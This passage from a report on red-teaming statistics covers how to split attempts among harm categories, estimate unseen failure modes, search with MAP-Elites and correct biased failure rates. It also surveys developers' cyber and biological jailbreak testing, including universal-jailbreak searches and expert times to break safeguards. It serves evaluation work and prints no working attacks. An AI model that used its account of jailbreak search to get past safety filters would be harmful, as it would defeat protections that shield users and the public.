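For four categories and 1,000 attempts, this comes to about 4,100 modes, more than the number of attempts, so the guarantee is useless at this scale. The bound also keeps growing, whereas the true shortfall eventually shrinks, because the modes the program missed are still there to find after the all-knowing oracle has used up its easy discoveries. The paper's main theorem therefore compares search times. With high probability, Good-UCB takes only slightly longer to reach a given level of completeness than the oracle takes to reach a slightly stricter level.

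These results assume that no failure mode can turn up in more than one category. Without that assumption, even the oracle's rule of always choosing the source most likely to yield a discovery can fail to find the most items. In an example from the paper, a searcher has two attempts and three sources. The first source always produces item A. The second produces A or B with probability 0.4 each and otherwise nothing of interest, and the third does the same with A or C. The oracle takes the certain discovery first and finds 1.4 items on average. Trying the second source and then the third finds 1.44, because both can also produce A.

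If the team counts each jailbreak as one mode, harm categories clearly overlap, since the same role-play prompt may work for both fraud and harassment. If it counts each combination of jailbreak and harm as a separate mode, the categories no longer share modes, but the team counts one weakness several times. Good-UCB may still work reasonably well with some overlap. In a simulation with overlapping sources, it found more items than sampling each source in turn did, though it stayed well behind the oracle.

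### How long a complete search takes

To compare Good-UCB with equal effort, Bubeck and colleagues consider a simplified case. Each category has $N$ equally likely prompts, a share $q_h$ of which are interesting, which here means that each fails in its own way. The search ends when the undiscovered share is at most $\theta$ in every category. When that share is $x$, an attempt finds something new with probability $x$, so reducing it from $q_h$ to $\theta$ takes about

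$$N\int_\theta^{q_h}\frac{dx}{x} = N\ln\frac{q_h}{\theta}$$

attempts. The best strategy makes this many in each category that starts above $\theta$. With equal effort, every category gets as many attempts as the worst one needs. The waiting times are therefore

$$N\sum_{h:\,q_h>\theta}\ln\frac{q_h}{\theta} \ \text{ for the best strategy, and } \ NK\ln\frac{q_{\max}}{\theta} \ \text{ for equal effort.}$$

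Good-UCB matches the best strategy as $N$ grows. The table uses the failure rates from the worked example as the shares, with $\theta = 0.01$. For the last column, the search ends when the undiscovered share, weighted by severity, is at most 0.1 in every category. All entries are multiples of $N$.

| Category | Interesting share | Equal effort | Best strategy | Best strategy with severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
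| Harassment | 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Fraud | 0.10 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.001 | 3.00 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Total | | 11.98 | 5.99 | 5.99 |

With 1,000 prompts per category, equal effort takes about 11,980 attempts and the best strategy takes about 5,990. But the best strategy never searches weapons help, the most dangerous category, because its share of 0.001 is below the threshold from the start, and this omission accounts for half of the saving.

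Once severity is added, weapons help gets more attempts than any other category. The total is the same only by coincidence. One of the 1,000 weapons-help prompts fails, a share of 0.001, so the roughly 2,300 attempts on that category would find it with probability 0.90.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives a general version of this weighting, in which each rarely seen state is weighted by its probability times its risk. Nobody knows the severity of a failure mode that has never appeared, so a red team would have to use one severity figure for the whole category.

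Multiplying Good-UCB's index by severity has the same drawback as it does with ordinary UCB, because the uncertainty bonus would send nearly all the attempts to weapons help. Koopman's split seems better for a category like this because the team has to state how likely it thinks a failure is and how hard it would be to find.

In an earlier version of their paper, Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier show that as the number of items grows, the best split fixed in advance finds as many as the oracle that reacts to every result. Chance variation averages out over many modes, so adapting helps mainly because the team doesn't know the shares at the start. When a category has only one or two modes, a single discovery can still be a good reason to change the plan.

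### Grouping failures into modes

All these methods need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. If the team in the Good-UCB example treats each different wording among its 20 fraud failures as a separate mode, it has seen 20 modes once each, and the estimated chance of a new one is 10%. If it treats all fraud as one mode, the estimate is zero. The 6% figure comes from a rule between these two. Pal and colleagues found the same effect in recordings from wearable sensors. Dividing the same 1,533 recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 kinds of movement steadily increased the estimated share of real use for which there was too little data.

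Automatic grouping doesn't remove this problem. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sorted the same 3,139 attack prompts in four ways, using each of two similarity measures with each of two grouping rules. One measure compared the prompts' meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to text. The other used a model that judges whether each of two prompts implies the other. One grouping rule put a prompt in a group if it was close to the group's leading member. The other built groups from chains of neighbours, so two prompts could be in the same group without being similar.

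| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Groups | Prompts in no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Leading member | 356 | 30% |
| Meaning | Chains | 167 | 25% |
| Mutual implication | Leading member | 463 | 50% |
| Mutual implication | Chains | 10 | 39% |

The last combination put 96% of the grouped prompts in a single group that mixed unrelated topics. About 81% of its grouped prompts were off topic, compared with 1.7% for chains with the meaning measure. Shelar and Desell used the same similarity threshold in all four rows, but the chain rule needed at least two prompts close together to start a group with the meaning measure and at least five with mutual implication. A team that counted each ungrouped prompt as a mode seen once would get a Good–Turing estimate between 25% and 50%, depending on the method.

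More groups also didn't mean higher scores. In new searches with 2,000 attempts each, the method that typically ended with two groups reached the same median score for its 50 most harmful prompts as one that ended with 55. But many of the two-group method's high-scoring prompts were variants of a few starting prompts, such as one about attacking databases. This repetition wouldn't have been visible in either the number of groups or the top score.

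A cheaper approach is to remove near-copies and then count topics. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts a successful prompt only if it shares few enough word pairs with earlier successes. It then takes up to 1,000 successes per category and counts the clusters in their embeddings. This measures how varied the prompts are, but two very different prompts may exploit the same weakness.

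For a developer, the most useful definition is probably the failure region from the software-testing model described earlier, meaning all the failures that one repair would fix. The developer can check a grouping by repairing one failure and retesting the others in its group. This is slow, and repairs to language models rarely affect only their target, but it makes the count reflect how many repairs the developer has to make.

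### Attackers and testers who change

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next attempt from the same source will find a new failure mode. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that, in security testing, the estimate covers an attacker who has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a tool that is no more efficient. It does not cover an attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak. If the estimate is 6% after 200 attempts by general testers, a chemist's first attempt could still have a much higher chance of finding a new mode.

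The source also determines what the estimate means. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's results measure how likely the fuzzer is to find a defect, while users' reports measure how many users would encounter it. A red team's results reflect only its own methods, so the estimate may not hold for real attackers, whose methods keep changing.

Testers can also distort the estimate by accident. If a tester repeats each of the 12 new fraud attacks once to confirm it, the team no longer has any modes it has seen exactly once, so the estimate falls from 6% to zero even though the team has explored nothing further. Telling testers to avoid old topics is a sensible way to search, but it raises the estimate because almost every success then looks new. Hu and colleagues do this for half of their prompts in one version of their method, showing the attacking model an earlier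 success and asking for a different topic.

Good-UCB avoids this problem only if the program chooses the category and then draws the attempt at random within it. If testers follow up promising leads, the team could reserve some random attempts in each category for the estimate and leave confirmations out of the count.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures without estimating how many remain. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible attacks into a grid. One axis might be the harm category and the other the style of attack. The program then repeats these steps:

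1. Pick a stored prompt and change it slightly.
2. Send the new prompt to the system, and have a judge score the reply.
3. Work out which cell of the grid the prompt belongs to.
4. Store the prompt if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there.

A repeat therefore earns nothing unless it is more harmful than the stored example.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, such as role play, slang and false authority. They train several attacking models and reward each for succeeding with a requested combination of category and style. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to raise an attacker's success rate but makes its prompts more alike. Their attackers covered about 28% more of the 154 combinations than those from earlier methods.

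*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared MAP-Elites with other searches, giving each method 15,000 queries. It sorted prompts into 625 cells by how indirect they were and how much authority their writer claimed. The table shows the number of cells in which each method found a reply with a harm score above 0.5. In PAIR and TAP, a language model keeps revising its attacks.

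| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| PAIR | 291 | 73 | 0 |
| TAP | 255 | 68 | 0 |
| Random prompts | 30 | 3 | 0 |

The comparison favours MAP-Elites somewhat, because it was designed to fill this grid. The zeros for GPT-5-Mini depend on the cutoff. Its scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50, so many cells would have counted under a slightly lower cutoff. Munshi and colleagues also report 173 harmful cells on Llama-3-8B for a fifth method, GCG, but that can't be right, since by their own figures GCG filled only 45 cells.

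A search can cover most of a grid and still miss the worst failure. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) ran MAP-Elites on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, and treated each cell as repaired once the search reached it. The worst remaining severity was 0.95 of the original maximum at 55% coverage, still 0.95 at 82%, and 0.62 at 96%. They also prove that coverage below 100% cannot by itself limit how severe the worst cell is. To set such a limit, a team would have to know how far every possible attack is from one it has tested and how quickly harm can change over that distance, and nobody has such a distance measure for ordinary language.

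A quality-diversity search also needs a rule for dividing attempts among the cells. If a team spread 1,000 attempts evenly over the grid of 14 categories and 11 styles, each cell would get about six and the weapons category about 71. At a failure rate of 0.001, those 71 attempts would have about a 7% chance of finding at least one failure. The team would probably do better to set the number of attempts for each category first, using Koopman's split or a minimum for the most severe categories, and then run a quality-diversity search over attack styles within each category.

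## Measuring rates with data from a search

Dividing a search's failures by its attempts in each category can give failure rates that are far too high or too low, and a longer search may not improve them. The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for random attempts whose number and content don't depend on what the search finds.

### How a search distorts the rates

A search distorts failure rates in three ways. Testers choose attempts they expect to succeed, return to categories where early attempts succeeded, and report the category that came out worst.

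Choosing promising attempts can distort the measured failure rate the most, as in the earlier run of 200 phishing prompts that all worked. Even if only half of a team's fraud attempts are variants of a jailbreak that works 60% of the time, and the rest are random attempts that work 10% of the time, the measured rate will average 35% instead of 10%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the same problem in experiments on the inner workings of neural networks.

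Returning to a category after early attacks succeed lowers its measured failure rate, even if every attempt is random. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5, and the team makes a second attempt only if the system fails on the first.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Probability | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply | None | 0.50 | 0 |
| Failure | Safe reply | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.25 | 1 |

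The observed rate averages $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.375$. As with the pooled pilot results earlier, later attempts can lower a high initial rate, but an initial rate of zero stays at zero. With a true rate of $p$, the same rule gives an average of $p(1+p)/2$, which is about half the true rate when failures are rare.

If 1,000 teams followed this rule and pooled their results, they would have about 750 failures in 1,500 attempts, which gives the correct rate of 0.5. The bias appears when each team calculates its own rate, because the teams with low rates have made fewer attempts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula

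$$E[\hat p_h] - p_h = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_h,\ n_h)}{E[n_h]},$$

where $n_h$ is the number of attempts in category $h$. In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the average number of attempts is 1.5, so the bias is $-0.125$.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that common bandit methods produce this downward bias in every category if two conditions hold. First, other things equal, a higher observed rate must never make a category less likely to get the next attempt. Second, when the program passes over a category, that category's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods can all meet both conditions.

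In their smallest example, a program tries two options once each, then tries the one with the better result again. With the worked example's rates of 0.20 for harassment and 0.10 for fraud, and ties going to harassment, the observed rates would average 0.192 for harassment and 0.064 for fraud. Fraud has the larger bias because its first result decides the third attempt whenever the first harassment attempt gets a safe reply, which happens 80% of the time. The first harassment result matters only when the fraud attempt succeeds.

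The bias doesn't always disappear in longer runs. Nie and colleagues simulated a program that always chose the option with the highest observed average, using outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 rounds the bias was still about $-0.2$, because the program never went back to options whose early outcomes were low by chance.

### Early stopping and the worst category

Shin and colleagues call the title of the paper by Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners, because the result covers only a category chosen in advance and a run of fixed length. Stopping at the first failure has the opposite effect. If a team keeps making random attempts in one category until the system fails, the observed rate averages

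$$\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p} .$$

For harassment this is 0.40, twice the true rate. For biological weapons help it is 0.0069, nearly seven times the true rate.

Reporting only the worst category also exaggerates the failure rate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time in each of 12 categories, and the team makes 100 random attempts in each. The highest of the 12 observed rates will average about 15%.

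Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect on leaderboards of language models. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that luck had inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. They also ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and a statistical correction reduced this error to 0.73. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar upward bias in the scores of systems chosen through tuning. A standard confidence interval didn't remove the bias, because the interval was centred on the inflated score.

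A red team can avoid the winner's curse by making fresh random attempts in the worst category and calculating its rate from those alone. The upward and downward biases don't necessarily cancel. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported average is always too high for one bandit method, which stops once a single option has had most of the tries and then reports that option.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

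If a program chooses categories at random with known probabilities, the team can correct for the choice afterwards. Let $e_t(h)$ be the probability, given all earlier results, that attempt $t$ goes to category $h$. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. After $T$ attempts, the inverse-probability estimate is

$$\hat p_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,:\,h_t = h} \frac{Y_t}{e_t(h)},$$

where $h_t$ is the category of attempt $t$. An attempt that had a one in ten chance of happening counts ten times. At each step the expected contribution is $e_t(h) \times p_h/e_t(h) = p_h$, whatever the earlier results were. The sum is divided by the fixed number $T$, so the number of attempts in the category, which depends on luck, can't bias the estimate.

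The correction doesn't work in the two-attempt example because the program never makes a second attempt after a safe reply. Suppose instead that it makes a second attempt with probability 0.9 after a failure and 0.1 after a safe reply. The expected value is then 0.40 for the plain average and 0.50, the true rate, for the weighted estimate. But in one run out of 40, a safe reply is followed by a second attempt that produces a failure. The weighted estimate is then $(0 + 1/0.1)/2 = 5$, a failure rate of 500%. The weighted estimate's average squared error is 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the plain average.

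Simulations by Nie and colleagues show the same trade-off. With 8 to 40 tries divided among two or five options, inverse-probability weighting gave a squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average. Holding out an extra sample at every step and estimating only from those samples raised the squared error by 1% to 35%, because half the data went unused. A third method estimates the true averages by finding the values that best explain both the results and the program's sequence of choices. It had a lower squared error than the plain average in every setting, but it requires knowing the exact selection rule and adding randomness to each choice.

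*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that the weights also make confidence intervals unreliable. In its example, a trial divides its first half equally between two identical treatments, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever did better. The weighted estimate for a treatment is more precise if the treatment did well in the first half, so across repeated trials the estimates don't follow a normal distribution, even with a million observations in each.

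Their solution starts from a running guess of the average and applies the inverse weights only to each outcome's distance from that guess. It also gives less influence to steps at which the option was unlikely to be selected. In simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even for an option with only about 50 observations out of 100,000. Ordinary intervals around the plain average missed the true value far too often when the options were equal or nearly equal.

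A red team should expect less when failures are very rare. In 50 random attempts to get weapons help, the system would nearly always give only safe replies, so a normal approximation would be meaningless. Starting from a guess also helps little when the true rate is close to zero. In the two-attempt example, a guess of 0.5 would cut the variance from 0.69 to 0.41, but at a failure rate of 0.001 it would hardly reduce the variance at all.

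### Why selection must be random and recorded

The weighted estimate works only if every category has a positive chance of selection at every step. A deterministic rule gives the chosen category a probability of one and the others zero. Dividing by one leaves the chosen category's results unchanged, and no weight can make up for the categories that had no chance of selection. The upper-confidence-bound method is deterministic, and so is the floor described earlier whenever it overrides the bandit.

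A team can instead pick among the four categories with equal probability for a random tenth of its choices. Each category then has a probability of at least 0.025 of being picked, so no weight can exceed 40. Thompson sampling gives every category some chance on its own, but that chance can become tiny, and the team has to calculate it by repeating the random draws many times.

The program must also record the probabilities as it runs. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes this kind of weighting as standard when inspections are selective and their probabilities are known and logged. Red-teaming records are often less complete, and with human testers there may be no probabilities to log. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments to compare attack methods because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

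Deterministic methods can produce valid confidence intervals in other ways. According to Hadad and colleagues, some intervals around plain averages remain valid however the program chooses categories, though they are often wide. In very long runs, ordinary intervals can also become valid if the number of attempts in each category settles at a predictable value. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) calls this property stability and cites a proof that a standard upper-confidence-bound method and Thompson sampling are both stable when one option is clearly best. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, shows that Thompson sampling is not stable when several options tie for best, because the split of attempts among them then depends on luck. These long-run results offer little reassurance to a team with 1,000 attempts.

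Category weights correct only for the choice of category. If the program picks fraud at random and the tester then uses the best known fraud attack, the weighted estimate for fraud applies only to that attack. Correcting for the choice of prompt requires importance weights within the category. Asiaee shows that the program may even change the distribution of prompts after every result, as long as it sets the new distribution before seeing the next result.

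### When adaptive choice does little harm

Adaptive choice among categories affects the measured rates much less if the attempts within each category are random and every category gets enough of them. It is like drawing a long list of random attempts for each category before testing starts, then using the results only to decide how far down each list to go. The first 100 attempts on any list are an ordinary random sample, whatever happens in the other categories.

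Suppose the team always makes the first 100 fraud attempts and makes another 100 only if it sees more than 10 failures. If the true rate is 10%, the observed rate will average about 9.4%. This bias of 0.6 percentage points is small compared with the standard error of two to three points. If the team instead made one attempt, and a second only if the first found a failure, the bias would be 4.5 points.

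This is why a method such as TS-Neyman can move attempts between categories and still produce a good overall rate. Morikawa and colleagues prove that its estimate approaches the true value and that, in the long run, it is as precise as if the team had known the best split from the start. The proof requires that attempts be sampled randomly within each category and that every category keep getting attempts. A search for failures usually doesn't sample randomly, and it can also stop giving attempts to some categories.

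### A combined plan for 1,000 attempts

A team that wants both failures and rates can divide its budget into three parts.

| Part | Attempts | How the team chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 (25 per category) | At random | Guide the search |
| Search | 500 | By any method | Find failures |
| Reserve | 400 (100 per category) | At random, from a list fixed before the search | Estimate rates |

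The search can use experts, bandit algorithms or variants of known jailbreaks, because the rates don't depend on its results. The team should publish the failures the search found as a list, with the number of attempts it took, and calculate rates only from the random attempts. The testers and any attacking model should not see the reserve list, and the team should run every attempt on it, without additions or substitutions. Shen and colleagues decide in advance which requests to run, because replacing slow ones with whichever finish first can bias the result.

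The next table shows what the reserve would deliver in the worked example.

| Category | True failure rate | Expected failures in 100 attempts | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 20% | 20 | 4.0 | Almost 0 |
| Fraud | 10% | 10 | 3.0 | Almost 0 |
| Self-harm advice | 2% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.90 |

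When weighted by usage, these attempts estimate the overall rate of 13.4% with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The team can add the pilot data, because the pilot was also random and its size was fixed, and this lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. The combined data are precise enough to detect a large change in the overall rate, and they give rough failure rates for harassment and fraud.

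The reserve can provide very little information about the failure rate for weapons help. If all 100 attempts are clean, the 95% upper limit is about 3%, or 30 times the true rate. Adding the 25 pilot attempts lowers the limit only to 2.4%. By Kaur's formulas, a clean result would barely favour a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%, but a single failure among the 100 would multiply the odds of the higher rate by 1.9. People should therefore check any flagged reply before counting it as a failure.

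The search can also show that the system is able to give dangerous help with weapons. One failure that the team can reproduce is enough to show this, and a random sample with no failures cannot rule that ability out.

Keeping a reserve lowers the team's chance of finding such a failure. Suppose the search uses all 500 of its attempts on weapons help and does no better than random attempts. The pilot, search and reserve together then have a 0.46 probability of finding a weapons failure. Without a reserve, the search could make 900 weapons attempts, and the probability would be 0.60. The reserve attempts are still useful because they produce about 32 failures on average across the four categories.

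### How large the reserve should be

The number of random attempts should depend on what the developer will do with the rates. If nobody will publish them or act on them, the pilot may be enough, and the other 900 attempts can go to the search. If a published rate or a release decision depends on the random attempts, the reserve should be larger and split differently among categories. In the next table, the team gives every category at least 25 random attempts and otherwise divides them as efficiently as it can for the stated purpose.

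| Purpose | Random attempts, including the pilot | Left for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall rate to within 3 percentage points | About 450 | 550 |
| Estimate the overall rate to within 2 percentage points | About 990 | 10 |
| Show that the weapons rate is below 1% | 374 | 626 |
| Overall rate to within 3 points and weapons rate below 1% | About 730 | 270 |
| Show that the weapons rate is below 0.1% | About 3,070 | None |

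The margins are for 95% confidence, and the weapons limits assume that no weapons attempt succeeds. Measuring the overall rate to within two percentage points uses nearly the whole budget, mostly on harassment and fraud. Lowering the weapons limit to 0.1% would require a larger budget or a more efficient method.

The team should fix the size of the reserve before looking at its results. If it wants to check after every attempt and stop at any time, it needs wider intervals. After 100 attempts, Asiaee's simplest interval for continuous checking extends 26 percentage points either side of the estimate, while a comparable interval for a fixed sample extends 14. More refined versions need far fewer attempts, but a reserve of 100 per category is easier to interpret if the team runs all of it.

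### Fresh samples after repairs

A developer will usually repair some of the failures that the search finds, and a rate measured before the repairs may not hold for the repaired system. The team should therefore run the reserve after the repairs and leave the pilot out of the estimate, since the pilot tested the old version. All four categories need new attempts, because a repair in one can change how the system behaves in the others.

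If the developer uses failures from the reserve to make further repairs, the team needs new prompts as well. Suppose the system fails on 10 of the 100 fraud prompts, and the developer trains it to refuse those 10. Running the same 100 prompts again might produce no failures, which would suggest that the failure rate is below 3%. But if the repair changed little beyond the system's responses to those 10 prompts, the true rate could still be 9%. At that rate, a new random sample of 100 prompts would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing no failures.

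Repeated rounds of repair and testing bring back the problem of early stopping. If the true rate stays at 3%, a fresh sample of 100 is clean only about 5% of the time. A developer who makes ten useless repairs and tests each with a new sample has a 39% chance of at least one clean result. The team should therefore report every round and decide in advance how many rounds to allow or how much larger each new sample must be.

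## How developers and benchmarks divide their effort

Public benchmarks tend to give every harm category the same number of prompts, while developers focus their most intensive work on the most severe harms. The largest red-teaming efforts that OpenAI and Anthropic described in the second half of 2026 tested whether models would help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The companies report these efforts in different units, such as hours, prompts, computing time or weeks of access, so outsiders can't convert them into shares of one budget.

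### Cyber and biological testing

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) has some of the most detailed figures. Three outside organisations tested the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. One of their aims was to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
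|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | 24 code scenarios and 200 queries | No working exploits, and useful information on 2 queries |

The first two testers sent about the same number of messages, but the counts aren't comparable because each Trajectory Labs task required a complete exploit, so a single attempt took many requests. Gray Swan's automated attacker got nothing useful on any of 100 plainly harmful queries. Both of its successes came from another 100 queries that also had legitimate uses. If the harmful queries were a random sample of such queries, this attacker would succeed on at most about 3% of them.

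The definition of a failure also affects the count. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks in 74 hours. Anthropic decided that one involved only permitted help and that six produced no working exploit. The other four produced working exploits, but with the help of a second, less capable model. The count is therefore 11, four or zero, depending on the definition.

Within cyber, Anthropic often divides its effort equally across test items. In one test, Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, had five tries at each of 50 groups of browser crashes and built a working exploit in 245 of 250 tries. In another, it had ten tries at each of 41 vulnerabilities and succeeded fully in 222 of 410. Equal repeats make models easy to compare, but the first test had little left to measure because the model almost always succeeded. If the two tests were weighted equally, Neyman allocation would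 assign about 3.6 times as many tries to the second as to the first.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that an automatic search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to about 80 years on a single A100, the graphics chip OpenAI uses as its unit. The best jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark about known software vulnerabilities, and on none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

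Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. They looked for universal jailbreaks in both biology and cyber, but OpenAI names two longer tests for checking their findings, both in cyber. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, or how their time and the computing time were split between the two subjects.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November account of a biology exercise with experts. The exercise had two scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour time limit. If everyone used the full time, it took 512 person-hours, about seven times what Trajectory Labs spent on cyber. This doesn't show that Anthropic spends more on biology, because the exercise measured how much the model could help experts, while Trajectory Labs tried to break safeguards.

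SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a developer might retest a severe category even when its past scores were good. SecureBio, an outside group of biology testers, received access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading screening, which earlier models had refused under the same conditions.

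OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so SecureBio had found a weakness in one layer of protection, not a way to bypass all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

### Everyday harms

For everyday harms such as harassment, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with the same two kinds of sample as GPT-5.5, a hard test set and a sample of real traffic. OpenAI chooses what goes into the hard set based on past weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, it merged its hate and harassment tests because they overlapped.

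OpenAI samples traffic uniformly at random, so each category gets attempts in proportion to its share of usage. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. A sample of 100,000 turns would therefore contain about nine such failures, and the estimated failure rate would have a relative standard error of 34%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 1.2 million turns. Samples of that size are practical only because programs write and grade the replies, and OpenAI warns that the automatic grades may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

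The same method predicted two significant changes from GPT-5.5. Violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real changes, this procedure could produce at least one false alarm up to 65% of the time. A team should therefore check an apparent change with a fresh sample before moving much of its budget.

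Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports that the model handled multi-turn conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. On single requests, it did slightly worse, mainly on illegal substances. If Anthropic set priorities by past weakness, its next round would concentrate on surveillance, influence operations and illegal substances, whereas setting them by severity would keep biological weapons near the top despite the improvement.

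Developers also use past failures to test repairs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and added new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Old jailbreaks can show whether a weakness has returned, but new attacks are needed to find others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when those later models refuse requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

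### What frameworks and laws put first

In their frameworks, companies set priorities mainly by the severity of the harm a model could enable. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on each. In it, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, the highest level, for cyberattacks and High for the other two.

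These levels describe what a model can do. In biology, OpenAI uses High for a model that could help novices make and use a known threat, and Critical for one that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic similarly has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a second for novel ones. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first but not the second.

A threshold can guide testing only if the team knows which results would cross it. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to state what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the second threshold. Without that score, outsiders don't know which results would change the decision, so they can't calculate the value of another biological test.

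Anthropic also rates the severity of jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task they work on, how much human effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain them. A jailbreak that is severe on all four measures is critical, and Anthropic had found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1. This scale helps a team decide which jailbreaks to pursue, but it doesn't compare the harm of a cyberattack with that of a biological weapon.

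For a similar reason, OpenAI gives priority to universal jailbreaks over those that work on only one task. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort would add up quickly, whereas a universal jailbreak could work for the whole attack. This priority makes sense for long cyberattacks, but a single bad reply about self-harm can do serious damage.

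The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the AI system
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers much the same risks and adds the automation of AI research. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

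None of these documents specifies how many attempts each risk should get. A developer could cover all four of the EU's risks and still give one of them 90% of its effort. Ordinary fraud and harassment aren't on the EU's list, so their share depends mostly on the developer's own policies.

### Expert time to break a safeguard

A success rate doesn't show how much work went into developing an attack. Two jailbreaks might each work on 90% of requests even if one took far longer to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in biology had risen from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

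The most recent comparable evidence for cyber is less precise. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and the institute expected further testing to find more. OpenAI had spent 700,000 hours of computing time on its own search, so a large automated search does not guarantee that experts will take long to find a jailbreak.

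Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of the policy, and learn immediately how the filters had classified each message. Their times therefore probably underestimate how long an equally skilled outsider would need. The times also don't show that cyber safeguards are weaker than biological ones, because the two sets of tests involved different models and perhaps different access.

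If testers find no break, the hours still give a limit. Suppose breaks arrive at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T} .$$

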